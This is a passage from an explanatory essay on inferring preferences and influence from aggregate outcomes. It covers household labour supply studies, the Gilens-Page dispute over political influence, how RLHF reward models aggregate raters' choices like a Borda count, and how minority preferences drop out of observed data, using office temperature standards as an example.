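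Suppose a couple receives an extra $1,000 of unearned income, and in response she works 7 hours less a year and he works 6 hours less. Later a change in divorce law leads her to work 10 hours less and him to work 20 hours more, because money has shifted from him to her. Let $r$ be her share of the extra $1,000 and $t$ the amount that the law shifted. If hours respond in proportion to money received,

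$$\frac{10}{7}=\frac{t}{1000\,r},\qquad \frac{20}{6}=\frac{t}{1000\,(1-r)}.$$

In the solution, she received 70 percent of the extra income and the law shifted $1,000 to her. The observer still doesn't know how they originally divided their money, because changes in hours reveal only changes in the division.

Chiappori, Fortin and Lacroix (2001), in *Marriage Market, Divorce Legislation and Household Labor Supply*, applied this approach to 1988 data on 1,618 American couples in which both spouses worked and were aged 30 to 60. Their first distribution factor was the proportion of men among people of the husband's age and race in the couple's state, since a wife has better alternatives where men are plentiful. The second was an index of how many of four features of state divorce law were likely to favour women, such as treating a professional degree as property to be divided.

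| One-point rise in | Wife's hours per year | Husband's hours per year | Estimated income shifted to wife |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage of men | −18 | +45 | $2,163 |
| Divorce law index | −46 | +81 | $4,310 |

Neither factor should have any effect in a unitary household, while the collective model allows both to matter, but only by changing the same influence weight. So if the divorce index affects wives' hours about two and a half times as much as the percentage of men does, the ratio should be the same for husbands. The estimated ratio for husbands was nearer two, but the estimates were so noisy that this difference was no evidence against the model (the test statistic was 0.024, and rejection required more than 3.84). A stricter version of the model, which included the sharing rule, was not rejected either, with a statistic of 2.58 against a threshold of 5.99.

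The researchers also considered whether the two factors simply reflected local job markets. If so, they should affect single and married people's hours in much the same way. The divorce index had no clear effect on singles' hours. The percentage of men had a clear effect on singles' hours in only one analysis, for women, and it was in the opposite direction from the effect on wives.

These results are good evidence against the unitary model but weaker evidence for efficiency, since imprecise data can fail to reject a false model. The couples' unearned income averaged only about $8,000, so a $4,310 shift from a one-point change in an index looks large. The researchers also studied only couples who had stayed together for several years, and left out younger ones partly because efficiency is more likely in stable marriages.

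Blundell, Chiappori and colleagues (2006) reached similar conclusions for British married couples without children, using the large changes in men's and women's wages over two decades. They rejected the unitary model but not the collective one, and estimated that wages strongly affect bargaining power.

### Inferring influence from known preferences

Political scientists often start from the other side. Opinion surveys tell them roughly what different groups want, and they try to infer whose preferences affect policy. In the office, this would mean asking both groups for their ideal temperature on many floors and comparing the answers with the thermostats. For floor $t$,

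$$s_t-a_t=w\,(b_t-a_t)+e_t,$$

where $e_t$ covers everything else that affects the setting. If these other influences are unrelated to what people want and have variance $\sigma^2$ on every floor, the usual least-squares estimate of the weight has variance

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat w)=\frac{\sigma^2}{\sum_t (b_t-a_t)^2}.$$

The observer can learn about the groups' influence only when they disagree, so if they always agree, no number of floors is enough. If their ideal temperatures are 0.2 degrees apart instead of 3, the observer needs 225 times as many floors to estimate influence equally precisely.

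Gilens and Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, applied this kind of analysis to the US government. They used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked whether people favoured or opposed a specific change in federal policy. For each question, they estimated support among middle-income people (the 50th percentile) and affluent people (the 90th percentile). They also recorded how many powerful interest groups supported and opposed the change, and whether the government adopted it within four years.

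They then estimated how strongly each group's position predicted adoption, first separately and then with all three in the same model.

| Coefficient for | On its own | With the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Middle-income citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

In Gilens and Page's analysis, middle-income support predicts policy well on its own, but its coefficient falls almost to zero once the model includes affluent support and the positions of interest groups. When four out of five affluent people favoured a change, its estimated chance of adoption was 45 percent, compared with 18 percent when one in five did. With similar shifts in middle-income support, the chance stayed at around 30 percent. Gilens and Page called this "democracy by coincidence", concluding that ordinary citizens often get what they want, but only because affluent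 people happen to want it too.

Middle-income and affluent people usually want the same things, which makes it difficult to separate their influence. Across the 1,779 questions, the correlation between their levels of support was 0.94. Some of that correlation comes from the surveys, since an oddly worded question can push both groups' answers in the same direction. Gilens and Page estimated this error by comparing similar questions asked in the same year, and after correcting for it they put the correlation at 0.78. A standard analysis without the correction gave implausible results, so their conclusion depends on having removed the right amount of error.

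### The dispute over who has influence

Bashir (2015) tested the method on simulated data in which he set each group's true influence, with the same correlations between preferences as in the corrected original data. When the true coefficient for middle-income citizens was about 0.4, more than half that of affluent citizens, the method still estimated it as essentially zero in over 20 percent of trials. These extreme errors disappeared when the correlations were lower.

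If the simulation closely reproduces the original analysis, the published uncertainty is far too small. Gilens and Page reported a standard error of 0.08 for middle-income citizens, which would make an estimate near zero almost impossible if the true value were 0.4. But high correlation normally makes a regression's estimates less precise without biasing them, and a correctly calculated standard error already allows for that. So the strength of the objection depends on how closely the artificial data resemble the real data.

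In another check, which doesn't depend on the simulation, Bashir swapped the two coefficients, giving 0.76 to middle-income citizens and 0.03 to affluent ones, and the model correctly predicted almost as many policy changes as before. The three groups' positions together explain only about 7 percent of the variation in what the government adopted, so most of what determines policy is missing from the model.

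A simpler approach is to count how often each group got its way on the questions where they disagreed. Bashir found that middle-income Americans got their way about as often as affluent ones. In 2017 the political scientists Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien published a count using the same data. Majorities of middle-income and rich people agreed on 1,594 of the 1,779 questions. On the other 185, the rich got the outcome they wanted 53 percent of the time and middle-income people 47 percent.

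These counts undermine the popular claim that the rich nearly always win, but they don't show that the groups have equal influence. The US government makes relatively few of the changes that surveys ask about, and Bashir notes that when the groups disagree, middle-income people oppose change more often than the rich do. Suppose middle-income people oppose 60 of 100 disputed proposals and favour the other 40, and the government adopts 30 percent of each kind without considering anyone's opinion. Middle-income people then get their way on 42 of the proposals they oppose and 12 of those they favour, so they win 54 of the 100 disputes without having any influence.

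Gilens and Page stood by their conclusion when they answered their critics in the *Washington Post* in 2016. They had already distinguished winning from having influence in their original article. They also pointed out that the disagreements concern important issues, including taxes, trade, corporate regulation and abortion. The people they call affluent had household incomes of only about $146,000, in 2012 dollars. In a separate survey, the views of the top 2 percent of earners were much closer to those of the top 10 percent than to the average person's. Gilens and Page therefore expect the truly wealthy to disagree with the public more often, and probably to have more influence than their estimates show. That is plausible, but their data can't confirm it, because national surveys include too few very rich people.

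European studies have found different amounts of political inequality. Wouter Schakel reported in 2021 that Dutch policy followed the preferences of people with high incomes much more closely than those of everyone else, although private money matters far less in Dutch elections than in American ones. Mikael Persson and Anders Sundell compared many countries and found that policy matched the preferences of the rich only slightly more often than those of other groups. But policy can match a group's preferences often even if the group caused none of it.

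None of these comparisons would detect influence over people's preferences themselves. Affluent people and interest groups spend heavily on shaping public opinion, and Gilens and Page acknowledge that their results are less informative about this than about contested decisions. In the office, the engineer beside the dial might have spent years persuading everyone that 22 degrees is the healthiest temperature. A survey would then find that the whole floor wants 22, but it wouldn't show the engineer's influence on that preference.

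## Training one reward model on many people's choices

The surveys behind the dispute over American policy recorded each person's income. Developers who train a chatbot on people's preferences usually leave out even that much. They pool thousands of choices and ignore who made each one.

The usual method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). A language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person, called a rater, picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a *reward model* to score answers. They then adjust the language model to write answers that score higher, while keeping it fairly close to the original.

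The reward model converts scores into predicted choices with the Bradley-Terry model, which is the Boltzmann model from the vase room applied to two options. If answers $a$ and $b$ have scores $\hat u(a)$ and $\hat u(b)$, the predicted share of raters who choose $a$ is

$$\sigma(\hat u(a)-\hat u(b))=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat u(a)-\hat u(b))}}.$$

Training adjusts the scores to fit the choices in the pool as closely as possible.

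For any pair of answers, the pool shows only what share of the raters chose each one, so it is aggregate data, like the count of open blinds. But the reward model has to give each answer a single score for everybody, so the score is a joint outcome, like the thermostat setting. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the model's input, such as the rater's identity or the standard she had in mind.

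### Why the scores follow a voting rule

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores rank answers by their *Borda count*, a voting rule that normally gives a candidate one point for every rival that a voter ranks below it. With pairwise choices, an answer's Borda count is its average share of wins against all the answers in the set $\mathcal A$:

$$BC(a)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_{c\in\mathcal A}p(a,c).$$

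Here $p(a,c)$ is the share of raters who choose $a$ over $c$, and an answer counts as winning against itself half the time. The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model that can give any answer any score.

The proof uses the fact that at the best fit, a small change to any one score cannot improve the fit. Setting the derivative for each answer's score to zero gives

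$$\lambda\hat u(a)+\sum_{c}\sigma(\hat u(a)-\hat u(c))=\sum_{c}p(a,c),$$

where $\lambda$ is a small penalty that stops the scores from growing without limit. Apart from the penalty, the left side is the number of wins the model predicts for $a$, and the right side is the number it actually gets, which is its Borda count times the number of answers. The left side is the same increasing function of the score for every answer. An answer with a higher Borda count must therefore have a higher score, and the reverse is also true.

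The result can differ from what most raters want and from what would be best for them on average, as in this example from the paper:

| Share of raters | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average value | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Borda count | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

Answer A has the highest average value, and 60 percent of raters choose it over B, as do 60 percent over C. But the reward model gives B the highest score, because 90 percent of raters choose B over C. If the developers had left C out, A would have scored higher than B. So the ranking of two answers can depend on which other answers the developers included.

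Raters can also change the result by lying. If the 60 percent who like A best claimed to prefer C to B, B's Borda count would fall to 0.40 and A would come first.

Developers can get a different voting rule by changing the formula that training minimises. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) constructs formulas that approximate two such rules. The Copeland rule ranks answers by how many rivals they beat, and the Kemeny rule picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest choices. Both would put A first in the example above. The paper tests its formulas only on synthetic data. Both rules use only the shares of raters who chose each answer, so they can't account for how much anyone cared.

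### A mild majority and a desperate minority

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. Low-income users may need this information to be able to afford college.

Suppose 80 percent of raters prefer an answer that leaves the grant out, by 0.1, and 20 percent prefer one that mentions it, by 1.0. The average advantage of leaving it out is

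$$0.8\times0.1-0.2\times1.0=-0.12,$$

so mentioning the grant is better on average. But if people always choose the answer they prefer, leaving the grant out wins 80 percent of the comparisons. The reward model scores it higher by $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, or about 1.39, and training then pushes the chatbot away from mentioning the grant.

No training method can always determine from raters' choices alone which of two answers is better on average. Suppose half the raters value answer B at 3 more than answer A, and the other half value it at 1 less. B is then better by 1 on average. If the first half instead value B at only 1 more, and the other half at 3 less, B is worse by 1 on average. The choices split evenly in both cases, so they can't be used to tell the cases apart. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) extends this impossibility result to a much broader class of models of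 how people choose.

Siththaranjan and colleagues identify a condition under which the reward model does rank answers by average value. Each rater's value for an answer can differ from the average, but these differences must follow the same distribution for every answer and be independent from one answer to another. The condition is plausible if the differences are mostly small matters of taste. It fails for the Pell Grant, which matters a great deal to a few people and hardly at all to everyone else.

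### How noise reveals strength of preference

As in the stag hunt, how rarely people choose the option they like less is evidence of how much they care. Suppose every rater follows the Boltzmann model with the same rationality parameter $\beta$:

| $\beta$ | Raters who choose to leave the grant out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 47% |
| 5 | 50% |
| 10 | 58% |
| No mistakes | 80% |

When $\beta$ is 1, well-off raters choose almost at random, while low-income raters pick the answer they need 73 percent of the time. The answer that mentions the grant then wins narrowly, and the reward model gets the average right. When $\beta$ is above about 5, the well-off majority chooses consistently enough for its preferred answer to win.

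Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average utility this loss of information can cost. They define *distortion* as the best achievable average utility divided by what the trained chatbot achieves, for the least favourable population. A distortion of 1 is perfect. If utilities lie between 0 and 1 and each rater makes one choice, every method has a distortion of at least

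$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}},$$

even with unlimited raters. This is 1.08 when $\beta$ is 1, but about 5 when $\beta$ is 10. More consistent raters make the worst case worse, because their choices reveal less about the strength of their preferences.

For large $\beta$, standard RLHF has a distortion of at least about $\beta$, twice this minimum, even when the chatbot is free to give any answer. If the chatbot has to stay close to the original model, the distortion can grow exponentially with $\beta$ or have no limit, depending on how developers choose the pairs. In this analysis the same is true of direct preference optimization, a popular method that skips the separate reward model.

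An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the minimum. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in head-to-head comparisons. But these are worst-case guarantees, not measurements of real chatbots. With perfectly consistent raters, Nash learning would leave out the Pell Grant too.

### What an even split can mean

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) show in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that when anonymous choices split 50-50, we can't conclude that people form two opposing camps.

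A rater's answer to a question is coded as $+1$ if she prefers A, $-1$ if she prefers B and $0$ if she has no preference. Her average answer, $m$, is the mean of the answers she would give if asked the same question many times. Across raters, $m$ has mean $\mu$ and variance $\tau$, and the probability of having no preference is $\alpha$. The variance $\tau$ measures firm disagreement, because it is large only if different people consistently give different answers.

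If the raters have to pick A or B, and pick at random when they have no preference, the share who choose A is $(1+\mu)/2$. The pool therefore identifies $\mu$ but says nothing about $\tau$ or $\alpha$ beyond the limits

$$\alpha\le1-|\mu|,\qquad \tau\le1-\alpha-\mu^2.$$

An even split means that $\mu=0$, which fits at least three very different groups of raters:

| Who the raters are | $\tau$ | $\alpha$ | Same rater agrees with herself | Raters who abstain if allowed |
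|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone answers at random | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| Two firm camps | 1 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 0 | 1 | 50% | 100% |

A lopsided result is ambiguous too. An 80–20 split for A might occur even if no rater prefers B, because 60 percent could prefer A while the other 40 percent have no preference and split evenly.

Developers can measure firm disagreement by asking the same rater the same question twice. If $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ are her two answers, then

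$$\tau=\mathbb{E}[Y_1Y_2]-(\mathbb{E}[Y])^2,$$

where $\mathbb{E}[Y]$ is the average answer in the pool, which equals $\mu$. The product $Y_1Y_2$ is 1 when her answers agree and $-1$ when they don't. Equivalently, $\tau$ is twice the difference between how often two different raters disagree and how often one rater disagrees with herself.

To measure indifference, developers can let raters abstain:

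$$\alpha=\Pr(\text{the rater abstains}).$$

As the table shows, neither change is enough to distinguish all three cases, but both together are.

The formulas assume that a rater's second answer is a fresh judgment. If she remembers her first answer and repeats it to seem consistent, the estimate of $\tau$ will be too high. People may also abstain because the question is tedious or embarrassing rather than because they have no preference. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on synthetic data generated to match the theory, so these problems did not arise.

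How firmly people disagree doesn't show how much the disagreement matters to them. For example, a well-off student may choose the answer without the grant every time but barely care which answer they get.

### Timing the choice

One way to measure strength of preference is to record how long people take to choose. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the *drift-diffusion model*, a standard model of decision-making in psychology. In this model, a rater's leaning wanders randomly but drifts towards the answer she prefers at a speed $v$, the difference in value between the two answers. She chooses one answer if her leaning reaches $b$ first, and the other if it reaches $-b$ first. She usually chooses sooner when her preference is stronger.

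This model gives the same choice probabilities as the Boltzmann model with $\beta=2b$, but the response times add information. In the Pell Grant example with $\beta=10$, low-income raters would take 5 units of time on average and well-off raters 23. The chatbot's developers would see that a narrow majority chose to leave the grant out, but also that the raters on the other side decided much faster.

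Echenique and colleagues estimate the average preference by giving each choice a weight that depends on its time:

$$\hat v=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\,w_b(t_i).$$

Here $z_i$ is $1$ or $-1$ depending on the choice, and $t_i$ is the time it took. The function $w_b$ is designed so that the expected value of $z\,w_b(t)$ is exactly $v$ for a rater with any drift $v$. Averaging $z\,w_b(t)$ over a mixed crowd therefore gives the crowd's average preference, even if each anonymous rater answers only once. Averaging the choices alone doesn't work, because the probability of choosing an answer levels off as the preference for it gets stronger.

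The method estimates $b$ from the response times but assumes it is the same for everyone, so a hasty rater will look like one who cares a lot. The basic model also doesn't account for the time it takes to read long answers.

In simulations, estimates that used response times kept improving with more data, while estimates from choices alone levelled off at the wrong value. The researchers also tested both methods on real data from 98 people choosing between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. They scored each method's estimate by how closely its direction matched the average of preferences fitted separately to each person, with 1 being a perfect match. With 5,000 choices, the timing method scored slightly higher, at about 0.998 compared with 0.993 to 0.994 for the choice-only method. These decisions are much simpler than comparing two chatbot answers, and standard datasets for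 training chatbots do not yet include response times.

### Keeping more than one score

Other researchers try to preserve the disagreement instead of finding a better average. Siththaranjan and colleagues' own remedy, *distributional preference learning*, gives each answer a range of possible scores. A wide range suggests that hidden context matters for that answer. Developers can then be cautious and judge an answer by the bottom of its range.

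Their main test used two conflicting standards rather than different groups of people. In their dataset, raters had judged some answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. GPT-3.5 relabelled half of the comparisons by the opposite standard, so the raters were partly simulated. The researchers then scored 187 pairs of answers to "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into helping with something harmful. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful answer higher in 25 percent of pairs. A distributional model that scored answers by the bottom 1 percent of their range did so in 13 percent, and was only 2 points less accurate on helpfulness.

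The method detected that the labels mixed two standards, since the answers explained much less of the variation in scores on the mixed data than on either half alone. But the fitted ranges depend on modelling assumptions, including that the two answers' scores vary independently. The choices can't confirm that a range is right, for the same reason they can't identify the average.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) trains several reward models and gives each a weight. The goal is *pairwise calibration*, which means that if 80 percent of raters prefer one answer to another, reward models with 80 percent of the weight should score that answer higher. The paper proves that a small collection of models can come close to this goal, and that the number needed is inversely proportional to the permitted average squared error.

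The tests used four datasets, three with human raters and one with scores from other models. Two to four reward models were enough to match the raters' split better than any single reward model that always picks a winner. That baseline is fairly weak, because a single Bradley-Terry model can also predict an 80–20 split if developers use its probabilities. The method also needs several raters for each comparison, which many training datasets don't provide or preserve.

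Calibration doesn't reveal the real groups. Suppose raters split evenly between preferring short and long answers, and also split evenly between preferring formal and casual ones. The raters who like short answers might all like formal ones, or they might all like casual ones. The two splits are the same either way, and Halpern and colleagues accept that recovering the true mixture is impossible.

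If the chatbot picks a reward model at random according to the weights, it will mention the Pell Grant in a random 20 percent of conversations, rather than to the 20 percent of students who need it. Halpern and colleagues also suggest showing users several answers or letting them choose which reward model to use, and either would work better here.

### Using what is known about the user

A chatbot that knows which group a user belongs to can give different groups different answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) trains a single system that does this for many groups at once, including overlapping ones. With enough data, the system achieves the minimum distortion from Gölz and colleagues' analysis within every group. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite answer, and the chatbot is free to give it, the group's distortion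 approaches 1.

A test of the method used people's real ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person. For the worst-served group, the distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning, which treats everyone alike. Developers have to choose the groups in advance and know each person's group, both during training and afterwards. Small groups are also harder to serve, because the number of raters needed for a given level of error grows in inverse proportion to the group's share of the population.

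Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, instead find groups by clustering raters according to the answers they preferred. In an entirely simulated study, they programmed 60 raters to prefer concise, detailed or technical answers, then trained a separate reward model for each cluster. Accuracy rose from 46.9 to 67.9 percent, and the gap between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 points. Because each programmed group had 20 raters, these results are weak evidence for the paper's claim that the method remedies majority dominance. They are better evidence that pooling incompatible tastes serves people badly even when no group outnumbers the others. The method needs to know which choices came from the same rater, so it would not work on a fully anonymous pool.

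*Personalization* means learning what each user wants. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, cites gains of 15 to 30 percent over ordinary models on a benchmark of personalized tasks. Personalization avoids the identification problem because it requires some history or stated preferences from each user, which pooling discards.

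### How much real raters disagree

In the three human-rated datasets that Halpern and colleagues used, the majority's average share of the vote ranged from 63 to 84 percent. The raters clearly disagreed, but these figures don't show whether they would disagree again if asked a second time.

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) let people accept more than one answer. For each of 107 prompts about local issues, three of the 20 Malaysian participants judged three answers. On 79 percent of the prompts, at least two of the three answers were acceptable to a majority. For a question about the year of Malaysia's independence, for example, someone might accept 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. Training towards the single most accepted answer would discard the other.

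The 79 percent figure is weaker evidence of distinct points of view than it seems. Participants accepted 65 percent of all the answers they saw. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80 percent of prompts would still have had two or more majority-accepted answers. The participants' written reasons are better evidence, because some participants defended the discarded answers on coherent practical or cultural grounds. The study also shows that people often find several answers acceptable, which a forced choice between two answers would hide.

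### The case for one pooled model

Gârbacea sets out the case for a single shared model before arguing against it. Chatbots trained on pooled preferences already serve hundreds of millions of people, and most users may be satisfied. Separate models cost more to build and run. A single model gives everyone the same standards, which makes it easier for outsiders to audit. A system that learns each user's values and weaknesses could become very good at manipulating them, or could show them only what they already believe.

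She disputes the claim that pooled models are good enough, arguing that satisfied users have nothing to compare these models with and that overall satisfaction can hide poor service to people with unusual preferences. She largely agrees with the other side on shared standards. She would personalize tone, length and technical level, but keep factual accuracy and safety the same for everyone.

Giving less weight to strong preferences can also be an advantage. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A Borda count limits how much a few fanatics can change the result, but it also limits the influence of students who need a grant.

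A pooled reward model can still favor different answers for different people, because it sees the whole conversation. Context is hidden from the model only if nobody mentions it. If a student says that her family has a low income, raters who read that prompt can prefer the answer that mentions the Pell Grant, whatever their own income, and the model can learn to score that answer higher. This works only if raters judge what would help the student rather than what they would want to read themselves. It also doesn't help a student who doesn't know that her income is worth mentioning.

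## How minority preferences drop out

A student who doesn't mention her income loses out before the reward model has any sign of what she needs. Other people make their preferences perfectly clear, and something later in the process removes them. Between a person's wanting something and a decision that takes account of it, there are four stages at which a minority's preference can disappear:

1. It never affects the state.
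2. It affects what people do, but the state shows no sign of it.
3. The state shows some sign of it, but the estimate loses it.
4. A system acts on the estimate, and so changes the evidence that the next observer will find.

More data of the same kind can help at the third stage, but it rarely helps at the others.

### Preferences that never reach the state

A group may be too small to pay for what it wants. Waldfogel (1999), in *Preference Externalities*, gives the example of someone who wants Afghan food in Fargo, North Dakota. A restaurant has fixed costs, so it will open only if enough other people there want Afghan food.

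Radio stations also have fixed costs, and Waldfogel studied them in 246 US markets. Black and white listeners had very different tastes. Two programme formats accounted for just over half of Black listening but less than 2.5 percent of everyone else's. He called a station Black-targeted if most of its format's listeners nationwide were Black. In markets without a Black-targeted station, all Black listeners necessarily listened to white-targeted ones. In markets with one Black-targeted station, two-thirds of Black listeners still chose white-targeted ones, and in those with four or more, only a third did.

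An observer in a market with no Black-targeted station might conclude that Black and white listeners have similar tastes. Data on how much people listen would do little to correct this mistake, because 17.3 percent of Black residents in such markets had the radio on in an average quarter of an hour, compared with 18.3 percent in markets with four or more Black-targeted stations. Comparing the market with others would help, but collecting ten more years of records from the same market would not.

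*Fixed Costs and the Product Market Treatment of Preference Minorities* uses the same kind of evidence to estimate influence weights, meaning how much a planner would have to care about each group to choose the stations that the market provides. The planner would have to care two to three times as much about a white listener as about a Black one, and 1.5 to 2 times as much about a non-Hispanic listener as about a Hispanic one. These weights result from stations needing large audiences, not from anyone's decision.

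People can also leave. If the accountants who most dislike the cold find jobs elsewhere, those who remain can put up with 22 degrees. A survey of the floor would then understate how many accountants the temperature has bothered, and more questionnaires wouldn't reach the people who left.

### Wants that adjust to what is available

Those who stay may stop wanting a warmer floor. Elster (1983), in *Sour Grapes*, called this *adaptive preference formation* and illustrated it with the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster thinks it is hard to justify keeping the grapes from the fox on the grounds that he doesn't want them, since he stopped wanting them only because he was convinced he would never get them.

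Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, applied a similar idea to poverty and oppression. People whom society treats badly may limit their desires to what is feasible, so their not wanting something may reflect only "an absence of hope". Sen accepted that desires are some evidence of what people value, but he objected to comparing the strength of different people's desires, because the comparison is biased against anyone who has learned to want little.

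Adaptation affects survey answers as well as observed states. An accountant who has got used to 22 degrees will leave the dial alone and sincerely say that the temperature is fine. She will give the same answer if she is asked again every month.

Philosophers disagree about what, if anything, is wrong with such preferences. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many of them are fully rational, and that this can be judged by the person's own appraisal. For example, a pianist with arthritis who comes to prefer listening over playing may be glad of the change. Dale Dorsey has argued that when a particular preference is problematic, the reason is something other than its having adapted. Eftekhari (2021), in *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences*, replies to Dorsey with a new account of what goes wrong. This dispute is mostly about whose wants ought to count. An observer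 trying to work out what people would want if they had more options has the same difficulty whether or not those people adapted wisely.

Observers can also easily see adaptation where there is none. Robeyns, in *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, describes three mistakes that the philosopher Serene Khader warns against: treating an outside obstacle as a state of mind, overlooking a trade-off someone has made, and failing to recognise a good life in an unfamiliar culture or class. An accountant who never asks for more heat may expect the manager to refuse, may have accepted the cold in return for a desk by the window, or may like 22 degrees.

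There is little evidence on how common adaptation is. Robeyns cites Tania Burchardt's study of British people born in 1970, which found that whether sixteen-year-olds who could stay in full-time education chose to do so depended heavily on past deprivation. This fits the theory, although some may have had good reasons to start earning. David Clark, writing about development studies, found only limited support for the claim that adaptation is widespread.

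### The office temperature standard

A well-known dispute about the temperature in real offices shows how hard it can be to find the point at which a group's preference was lost. Women are not a minority in most offices, but we can still ask whether the people who decided the temperature took account of them.

In *Energy consumption in buildings and female thermal demand*, Kingma and van Marken Lichtenbelt (2015) pointed out that indoor climate regulations rely on a model of comfort from the 1960s. The model's standard value for metabolic rate, which determines how much heat a body gives off, comes from an average man. They warned that this value might overestimate women's metabolic rate by up to 35 percent.

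According to Science News' *Building standards aren't to blame for chilly offices*, the standard man is 40 years old, weighs 70 kilograms and produces 58 watts per square metre of body surface at rest. Kingma measured 16 young women doing light office work in T-shirts and sweatpants. They averaged 48 watts, so the standard figure was about 21 percent too high for them. They were comfortable between 23 and 26 degrees.

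The building scientist Gail Brager told Science News that metabolic rate is not a very important factor in the standards for office temperature, although many news reports concluded that offices are cold because engineers designed them for men. The standards rest mainly on experiments in which men and women wore the same clothes, did the same tasks and rated their own comfort. According to REHVA, a European federation of heating and ventilation associations, the 32 men in one experiment preferred 25.0 degrees on average and the 32 women preferred 25.1. In larger experiments, the averages were 25.4 for men and 25.8 for women. REHVA also argues that Kingma should have measured 16 men under the same conditions.

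REHVA's table of recommended temperatures supports the critics. Its summer range for one standard category of office is 23 to 26 degrees, the same range that Kingma's 16 women found comfortable. But many offices don't follow the recommendations. A 2009 study of 100 office buildings found average temperatures of 22.9 degrees in summer and 23.4 in winter, so the buildings were colder in the season when people wear less.

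Women bear most of the discomfort. In *Overcooling of offices reveals gender inequity in thermal comfort*, Parkinson, Schiavon and colleagues (2021) analysed 38,851 survey responses from 435 US office buildings. They found that 38 percent of respondents were dissatisfied with the temperature, and the odds of dissatisfaction were 1.8 times as high for women as for men. Men made only 24 percent of the complaints about cold in summer. Brager, one of the researchers, accepted that the problem exists but doubted the metabolic explanation for it. The pattern is strong, though the buildings in the survey may not be typical.

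The experiments behind the standard included women's preferences, which dropped out later, when somebody set the thermostat. The metabolic explanation also risks the opposite error of making a group look more distinct than it is. In the same clothes, women's and men's ideal temperatures differ by less than half a degree, though somebody who saw only the complaints might conclude that women want a much warmer office. REHVA reports that women are more sensitive to temperatures that depart from their ideal, especially colder ones, and that they tend to wear lighter clothes in summer. Brager points out that any two people differ far more than the sexes do on average, so separate thermostat settings for women and men would still leave many of both uncomfortable.

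### Behaviour that leaves no trace

People who are cold usually do something about it, but they often leave the thermostat alone. Parkinson and colleagues also collected 16,791 Twitter posts about cold offices. Women often mentioned sweaters, jackets and blankets, while men did not. If an accountant puts on a cardigan and leaves the thermostat at 22 degrees, she has acted on her preference, but no number of thermostat readings will show it.

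The robot in the vase room has the same difficulty inferring Alice's preferences about carpets. Shah and colleagues note that the final state would look the same however she feels about walking on them, since a carpet doesn't show who has crossed it.

Sometimes a minority preference leaves a trace, but someone else removes it. Suppose an accountant turns the dial up to 24 twice a day, and an engineer turns it back after 15 minutes each time. The dial is then at 24 for 30 minutes of an eight-hour day, so a visitor who comes at a random moment that day has a 1 in 16 chance of seeing it there. The observer who comes after hours will never see it there. Here more readings would help if they were spread over the working day, but they would show only that people disagree, not who wants what.

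At home, too, the setting depends on how these disagreements end. Sintov, White and Walpole (2019), in *Thermostat wars?*, asked 112 people in Columbus, Ohio, to report thermostat changes and any discussions about the temperature every night for two weeks. Households were more likely to adjust the thermostat on days when people agreed from the start or reached a compromise. Men reported more agreements and compromises than women, and women were slightly more likely to report unresolved conflicts. Only one person in each household kept a diary, so the researchers couldn't compare two accounts of the same argument. They admit that researchers, including themselves, often assume that a household's energy use represents the preferences of each person in it.

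### Losing a group in the estimate

An observer can miss even a preference that clearly affects behavior if they have no category for the people who hold it. Suppose 5 percent of a firm's staff get migraines from bright light and always close their blinds, and they are spread evenly across departments. Each department then has slightly fewer open blinds than it otherwise would, but the observer can't distinguish this from ordinary variation using departmental figures, however many blinds they count.

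Preferences can also drop out because the options people choose between don't reflect them. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed 1,500 answers from people in 75 countries describing, in their own words, how an AI should behave. Truthfulness came up in 49 percent of the answers, and no other value came up in more than a quarter. Even those who asked for truthfulness meant different things by it, such as citing sources, deferring to experts or being willing to state unpopular views. A rater who picks the better of two answers can't ask for something that neither offers, however many such comparisons she makes.

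The percentages are rough. The answers averaged only 40 words, so people surely left out other things they want, and two people who independently classified a sample of the answers agreed only moderately. But the answers include wants that a forced choice would have missed.

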